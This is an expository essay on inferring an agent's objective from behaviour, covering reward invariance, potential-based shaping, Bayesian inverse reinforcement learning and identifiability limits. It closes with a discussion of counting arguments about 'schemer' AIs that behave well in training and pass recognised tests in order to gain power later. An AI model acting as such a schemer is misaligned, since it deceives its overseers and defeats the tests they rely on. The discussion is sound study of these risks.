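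The infinitesimal ranking avoids the earlier problem that comparing densities at two different values depends on the scale, because here the agent compares several densities at the same value. Switching to Fahrenheit multiplies all of them by 5/9, which preserves their order. The ranking also matches the one given by a sufficiently narrow tolerance.

The weakness of infinitesimal credence is that an infinitesimal chance of one unit of reward is worth less than any positive real cost. An agent that cares at all about its electricity bill would choose the cheapest heater and use its exact goal only to break ties. Easwaran's way of breaking ties, by looking at what is possible, accomplishes less because it doesn't rank the heaters against each other. It only ranks each heater above leaving the tank at 15 °C, since any of them might produce exactly 20 °C.

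The problem disappears if some act has a nonzero probability of hitting the target exactly. A device that produced exactly 20 °C with probability one in a million would rank above every heater in the table, even if it boiled the tank the rest of the time. A digital thermometer can also remove the problem. If the agent gets its reward when the display reads 20.0, the target is actually the range from 19.95 to 20.05 °C.

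An observer can use this to infer the agent's goal. Suppose the agent knows that every heater's result has a smooth density, and it pays extra for the fine one. Neither the exact goal nor its infinitesimal version would justify the expense, so the agent must care about getting close to the target.

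## From one number to whole objective functions

The allocator's share w is a single number, but most objectives score many outcomes. With n possible outcomes, an objective is a list of n scores. An agent with that objective chooses the option with the highest expected score, which is the average of the outcomes' scores weighted by their probabilities. An observer can also put jumps (positive probability) on particular lists, but very different lists can lead to the same choices.

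### Scores for three outcomes

Suppose an item can go to Ann, go to Bob or stay in the store, and the allocator scores these outcomes 1, 1 and 0. It must choose between giving the item to Bob and tossing a coin, in which case the item goes to Ann on heads and stays in the store on tails. Giving it to Bob scores 1 and the toss scores 0.5 on average, so the allocator chooses Bob. With scores of 5, 5 and 2, it compares 5 with 3.5 and again chooses Bob.

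The scores 5, 5 and 2 are three times the original scores plus two. Adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to every option's expected score. Multiplying every score by a positive number multiplies the differences between expected scores by that number. Neither operation changes which option has the highest expected score. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) cites John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's result that no other change preserves every choice between gambles.

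With three outcomes, this leaves one number to learn. Let a be Ann's score minus the store's, and b be Bob's score minus the store's. If neither is negative and they aren't both zero, then

w = a/(a + b)

is the same for every list that leads to the same choices. This w measures how much the allocator values Ann getting an item compared with Bob getting it, not how often she gets one.

| Scores for Ann, Bob and the store | a and b | w |
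|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 3 and 3 | 1/2 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 3 and 1 | 3/4 |
| 7, 3, 1 | 6 and 2 | 3/4 |

The constant and the multiplier account for two of the n numbers, leaving n − 2, except in the case of complete indifference, where every outcome has the same score. Complete indifference forms its own class, and an observer can give it its own jump.

An observer should therefore assign a jump to a whole class of equivalent lists. Suppose an observer gives a credence of 0.1 to each of the lists (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 0), (5, 5, 2) and (3, 1, 0). The first three all value Ann and Bob equally, so the observer has made valuing them equally three times as credible as valuing Ann three times as much as Bob. If the observer instead gives 0.2 to the whole class with w = 1/2, no choice depends on how that 0.2 is divided among the lists in the class.

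Exact equality can be much easier to detect in an allocator that maximises a score than in one that draws lots. A perfect maximiser gives every item to the same person if its scores for Ann and Bob differ at all. So one item for Ann and one for Bob are enough to establish that w is exactly 1/2, provided the observer's prior gave that exact value some probability, however small. An observer whose prior was a smooth density gave that pair of handouts a probability of zero, so they can't apply Bayes' rule without dividing by zero. But if the allocator sometimes picks the worse option by mistake, two handouts prove very little.

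### Rewards along the way

Many agents act in a series of steps, and a reward function scores each step. Agents usually discount future rewards. In the examples here, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to change a reward function without changing the best behaviour. Their technique, potential-based reward shaping, can use any function Φ, called a potential, that gives a number to each state of the world. With a discount factor of 0.9, it adds 0.9 × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward for every step. Over a series of steps, the potential of each state along the way is added once and subtracted once, and after discounting the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, which the agent cannot change.

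Suppose the allocator gets a reward of 10 for delivering an item and nothing for loading it onto a van. Let the potential be 5 when the item is on the van, and 0 when it is in the store or delivered.

| Step | Original reward | Amount added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the van | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Deliver the item | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 |
| Unload the van | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |

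Loading and then delivering is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original rewards and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the new ones. Loading and then unloading is worth 0 under both. The new function looks like the objective of an allocator that values loading vans for its own sake, but a perfect maximiser would behave the same way under either function.

The subtractions are essential. If the reward includes 4.5 for loading but omits the −5 for delivering or unloading, loading and unloading forever is worth 4.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 23.7, while delivering the item is worth only 13.5. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward design to additions that don't come from a potential. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any such addition can change the best behaviour.

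Even adding a constant to every reward can be risky when the agent acts in steps. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences, points out that a constant is harmless only if something controls the number of steps. Suppose delivery ends the allocator's job and someone adds 2 to every reward. Loading and delivering is then worth 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8, but waiting in the store forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20.

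### What behaviour leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions an observer can tell apart using different kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how the agent chooses.

| What the observer learns | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions of a perfect maximiser | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| How often a noisy chooser takes each action | Shaping, and changes that keep each action's average reward the same |
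| Preferences between gambles over whole histories | Scale, shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for steps that can't be reached |
| Noisy comparisons between parts of histories | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

The noisy chooser in this table picks better options more often, by an amount that depends on how much better they are. We can therefore infer the size of its preferences from its mistakes, whereas we can infer only the order of a perfect maximiser's preferences. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a similar result for noisy choosers, which it traces partly to economists' work from 2002. Agents that don't discount at a constant rate need their own versions of shaping, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) constructs separate ones for naive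 and sophisticated planners.

Observing behaviour can't change the relative credence of two functions that predict the same choices. If the observer starts with 0.06 on "delivery is worth 10 and nothing else matters" and 0.02 on the version that rewards loading, the first will remain three times as credible as the second after any number of deliveries, though reading the designer's code could change that ratio.

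Two functions can also be equivalent in one environment but not in another. If half of all delivery attempts succeed, a reward of 10 for each success has the same average as a reward of 5 for each attempt, so both lead to the same choices. If a better road raises the success rate to 90 percent, the averages become 9 and 5. An allocator offered another task worth 7 would then refuse it if rewarded for successes but take it if rewarded for attempts. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of data, what an observer learns in one environment puts essentially no constraint on an action's average reward wherever the action's consequences have changed.

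*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that watching an agent in sufficiently varied environments lets an observer learn a reward function that transfers to new ones, even if the observer can't fully identify the agent's reward function. Often an observer needs less than that. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only for a reward function that leads other players to respond in approximately the same way, but shows that watching one fixed pair of strategies can be insufficient even for this.

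So the right size for a class depends on what the observer wants to predict. An observer who will only ever see the old road can put a single jump on "values deliveries", but one who expects the road to improve should divide that jump between a reward for success and a reward for trying.

### Inferring a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. Early methods picked a single function. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed choosing the one under which the observed behaviour beat every alternative by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), instead combined prior knowledge with the agent's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions.

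The updating works as it did for the allocator's share, but the prior is over reward functions instead of w. The new part is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed actions under each reward function. It comes from the noisy chooser, for which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × value), where β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option.

For example, let the allocator score an item for Ann as w, an item for Bob as 1 − w, and an item left in the store as 0. It repeatedly chooses between giving an item to Bob and the coin toss between Ann and the store. Bob's advantage is (1 − w) − w/2, or 1 − 1.5w. With β = 4, the probability of choosing Bob is

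1/(1 + e^(−4(1 − 1.5w))),

which is 0.73 if w is 1/2 and 0.60 if w is 0.6.

Suppose the observer assigns credence 0.2 to w being exactly 1/2, spreads the remaining 0.8 uniformly from 0 to 1, and sees the allocator choose Bob 73 times in 100. The probability of that count is about 0.090 if w is exactly 1/2, and about 0.0085 when averaged over the uniform distribution. The Bayes factor is 10.6, which raises the credence in exactly 1/2 from 0.2 to 0.73.

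If the allocator chooses Bob only 65 times, that credence becomes 0.37. The other 0.63 is spread around 0.56, so the posterior average of w is 0.54. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm estimates this kind of average. The average can be useful for deciding what to do, but it describes the observer's beliefs poorly, because the observer has credence 0.37 that w is exactly 1/2 and zero credence that it is exactly 0.54.

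The observer's assumption about β also matters. An allocator with w = 0.6 and β = 10 chooses Bob over the coin toss 73 percent of the time, exactly as often as one with w = 1/2 and β = 4, because 10 × (1 − 0.9) and 4 × (1 − 0.75) are both 1. After watching the first allocator make 10,000 choices, an observer who wrongly assumes that β is 4 would be about 96 percent sure that w is exactly 1/2. The jump makes this error worse by letting the observer become confident in a single exact value that is wrong.

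The observer can discover the mistake by having the allocator choose directly between Ann and Bob. The observer expects the allocator to choose each of them half the time, but an allocator with w = 0.6 and β = 10 chooses Bob only 12 percent of the time.

### When the true objective isn't on the list

Suppose the allocator has no view about shares and gives each item to whoever needs it more. Over the first 10,000 items, Ann and Bob happen to take turns being the needier one, so each gets 5,000. An observer who considers only shares and started with a jump of 0.5 at w = 1/2 is now 99 percent sure that the allocator is committed to equal shares. Then Ann falls ill and needs nine items out of ten, so the allocator gives her that many.

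Because the observer had given no credence to objectives that depend on need, the evidence could only pick out the value of w that best fitted the data. The same thing happened with Jaynes's robot when the true defect rate was missing from its list.

Even a tiny credence would have been enough if the observer had also recorded who needed each item more. Suppose 100 items are split evenly, and each goes to the person who needs it more. No fixed share gives that exact sequence a probability above 1/2^100. The hypothesis that the needier person gets each item 99 percent of the time gives it a probability of 0.99^100, or about 0.37. That is about 5 × 10^29 times as high, so a starting credence of one in a million in this hypothesis would rise to near certainty.

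An observer who hasn't thought of need can still notice that something is missing if they kept the order of the allocations and not just the totals. If w is 1/2 and the draws are random, the probability that a hundred items alternate perfectly between Ann and Bob is about 1.6 × 10^−30. Seeing this pattern gives the observer a good reason to look for the right objective, though it doesn't reveal what it is.

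Observers face a similar problem with their models of how agents choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think that no realistic model will be completely free of error, because a full account of how preferences produce human behaviour would have to solve much of psychology. They cite Chan and colleagues (2021), who experimented with many models from behavioural psychology and found that wrong models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, which shrank as the models improved. They also cite Freedman and colleagues, who showed that an observer who is wrong about which options the agent had can be catastrophically wrong about its reward function.

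For example, an observer who doesn't know that Bob's street was closed for a month will read his missing items as a preference for Ann. The 2026 review of travellers' choices likewise warns that when a model leaves something out, the inferred rewards can absorb people's beliefs and constraints.

Agents also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models of people's mistakes assumed the way people behave stayed fixed, and it studies agents that are still learning. If a new allocator sends Bob's items to the wrong address for its first week, those handouts are evidence about what it knew rather than what it wanted.

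### Preferences and mistakes

An observer who isn't sure how an agent errs has to infer its objective and its mistakes together. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations aren't enough to separate them.

A planner is the procedure that turns an objective into behaviour. If an allocator gives Ann 60 percent of the items, the observer could explain this in at least four ways.

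| Objective | Planner |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | Pursues the objective but favours Ann by mistake |
| Doing exactly what the allocator does | Pursues the objective perfectly |
| Avoiding exactly what the allocator does | Does the opposite of what the objective requires |
| None, since every outcome scores the same | Gives Ann 60 percent whatever the objective is |

All four predict the same handouts, so observing a handout can't change their relative credence. Any difference in credence has to come from the prior, and the obvious candidate is one that favours short programs.

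Let L be the length of the shortest program that reproduces the allocator's behaviour. Any complete explanation has to reproduce that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than L. The last three explanations need only that program and a short fixed instruction, such as "give the highest score to whatever this program does", so they are nearly as short as any explanation can be. The realistic explanation has to specify an objective and a separate list of mistakes, which may take more bits. If L is 1,000 bits, the fixed instruction takes 20 bits and the realistic explanation takes 1,100 bits, then program-length weights favour each of the unrealistic explanations over the realistic one by a factor of 2^80.

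Skalse and Abate say the result shows that a learner biased towards joint simplicity always faces degenerate solutions of this kind. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to recover human values by compressing a record of human behaviour.

Observers can still infer preferences if they bring in assumptions about mistakes from elsewhere. For instance, psychologists have found that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future and often dislike risk, and researchers have built both findings into inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument allows this because the inference relies on these extra assumptions, not on simplicity alone. However, the inferred objective is only as good as the assumptions.

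The observer could also learn about the agent's mistakes first, for example by watching it on tasks where its objective is already known. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward function in separate steps, but found significant practical difficulties. The agent may also make different mistakes on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones.

For a machine, the most direct reply is to look inside it. If the observer sees that the allocator is set to 0.5 and that a faulty rounding routine favours Ann, they know that her extra items are a mistake. The theorem is about what behaviour and simplicity can establish, and the settings are a different kind of evidence. People don't have a settings file, but their stated aims and their regrets about their own actions can serve a similar purpose if the observer has reason to trust what they report.

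### What most possible goals are like

Some arguments about AI start from the whole space of possible goals. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith considers whether training might produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. One argument is that a very wide range of long-term goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to perform well. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that perform well, so, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, which gives scheming substantial weight because an AI could become a schemer in many ways, unless there is a reason to think that training avoids it.

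Arguments like these can run together three claims:

- Under a density, every exact goal has probability zero.
- Under a stated distribution, a small region of goals has a small probability.
- Training is unlikely to produce a goal in that region.

Every exact goal has probability zero, so that probability can't show that good goals are less likely than bad ones. It also can't show that training will miss a region around the good ones. For example, after enough evenly split draws, an observer with a smooth density is nearly certain that w is close to 1/2, but still gives zero credence to exactly 1/2 and to every other exact value, including the true one.

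Claims about regions are more informative, but they depend on the distribution. For ten weights, the uniform density gave a cell of side 0.01 a probability of 10^−20. If the observer instead spreads credence evenly over log odds from −10 to 10, a cell of the same size centred on a target in which every weight is 1/2 has a probability of about 10^−27. As with Bertrand's chords, "a random goal" has no definite probability of being good until somebody specifies how the goals arise.

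In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one commenter defends counting arguments by saying that most goals are misaligned under every measure that seems reasonable. This is plausible for distributions unrelated to the target, as the two calculations suggest. But developers choose training data to reach a target, so the distribution of goals after training depends on that target. Someone could count distributions instead of goals and find that few favour the target, but they would still need to know how likely each distribution is.

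The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar objection in a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He wrote that most of the directions in which he could fire a gun would miss the target, but that this is little evidence about whether he would hit it if he were aiming at it. This is correct, but aiming helps only if the gun is accurate enough, so the next question is how closely training can match an AI's objective to the intended one.

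### How much training pins down

Suppose training sets each of the ten weights to its target with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.002. The probability that a weight ends up within 0.005 of its target is 0.988, and the probability that all ten do is 0.88, so the cell around the target is now by far the most likely result.

But suppose three of the weights never affect the AI's performance in training and stay uniformly distributed. Then the probability of the cell falls to about 9 × 10^−7. Training can't correct a weight that makes no difference to the behaviour it rewards, just as the observer can't use the evidence to distinguish two reward functions that lead to the same choices.

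The best case for taking counting arguments seriously comes from a commenter in the same discussion. The commenter argues that a capable AI with almost any long-term goal would do well in training, because that is the best way to get into a position to pursue that goal. If so, rewarding good behaviour doesn't favour good goals over bad ones, and the result depends on which goals the training process tends to produce anyway.

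*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues against inferring the results of training from the number of possibilities. It applies the same reasoning to a case where the result is known. A neural network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples. Almost all of them are wrong about almost every other sum. If each of these functions were equally likely, the chance of getting at least half of the remaining sums right would be roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000, yet trained networks do generalise to sums they haven't seen.

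Networks can also implement the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do well on their training data and badly on other data. They found many such networks close to the one that ordinary training produces. The bad networks were less than 53 percent accurate on new data, where guessing would score 50 percent, while the ordinary one reached 98.5 percent.

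These results refute any argument that infers what training will produce merely from the number of possibilities. They don't explain how training leads to one goal rather than another. Developers can find out that a network can't add by testing it on new sums, but a schemer would, by definition, do well on tests it recognised. To extend the result about addition to cover goals, someone has to identify the property that makes an outcome of training more likely and show that good goals have it.

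Simplicity is a natural candidate. Several commenters say that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, because a short description leaves many details open, so many networks fit it. On this view, counting predicts that networks generalise well, since simple rules like addition correspond to more settings of the network than complicated ones do. A sceptic in the same discussion asks what counting adds once simple goals get more weight. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, most possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but an observer can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

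An experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), which the sceptic cites, shows how much the details of training matter. They trained an AI on a video game in which it had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right rather than to collect the coin, two goals that led to the same behaviour in those levels. When they moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels, the AI learned to collect it. This is encouraging for cases where developers know which goals they need to separate and can build levels that separate them. The result is less informative about an AI that could recognise the altered levels as tests.

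Belrose and Pope conclude that the credence in scheming arising spontaneously should be perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their objection to counting arguments doesn't support a number that low, because showing that an argument fails doesn't show that its conclusion is false. They also need evidence that training works against scheming, which they discuss only briefly. For example, they say that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle cues.

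They also question whether AIs have exact goals at all. On the view they call goal realism, a goal is a separate part of the system that causes its behaviour. They instead favour the view that goals are descriptions people apply to patterns of behaviour, and they argue that goals with precise contents can't exist in the physical world. For example, a frog snaps at flies, which in its surroundings are also small black dots. On their view, there needn't be any fact about whether the frog is aiming at flies or at small black dots.

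The allocator with 0.5 in its settings is a counterexample to the general claim, because that number is a separate part of the machine and causes the handouts. A trained network may be more like the frog. If no fact settles whether its objective is exactly w = 1/2 or another that produces the same behaviour in every situation, an observer loses nothing by putting a jump on the whole class of equivalent objectives. If the network's behaviour only roughly fits any objective, there may be no exact value for the observer to have a credence in.
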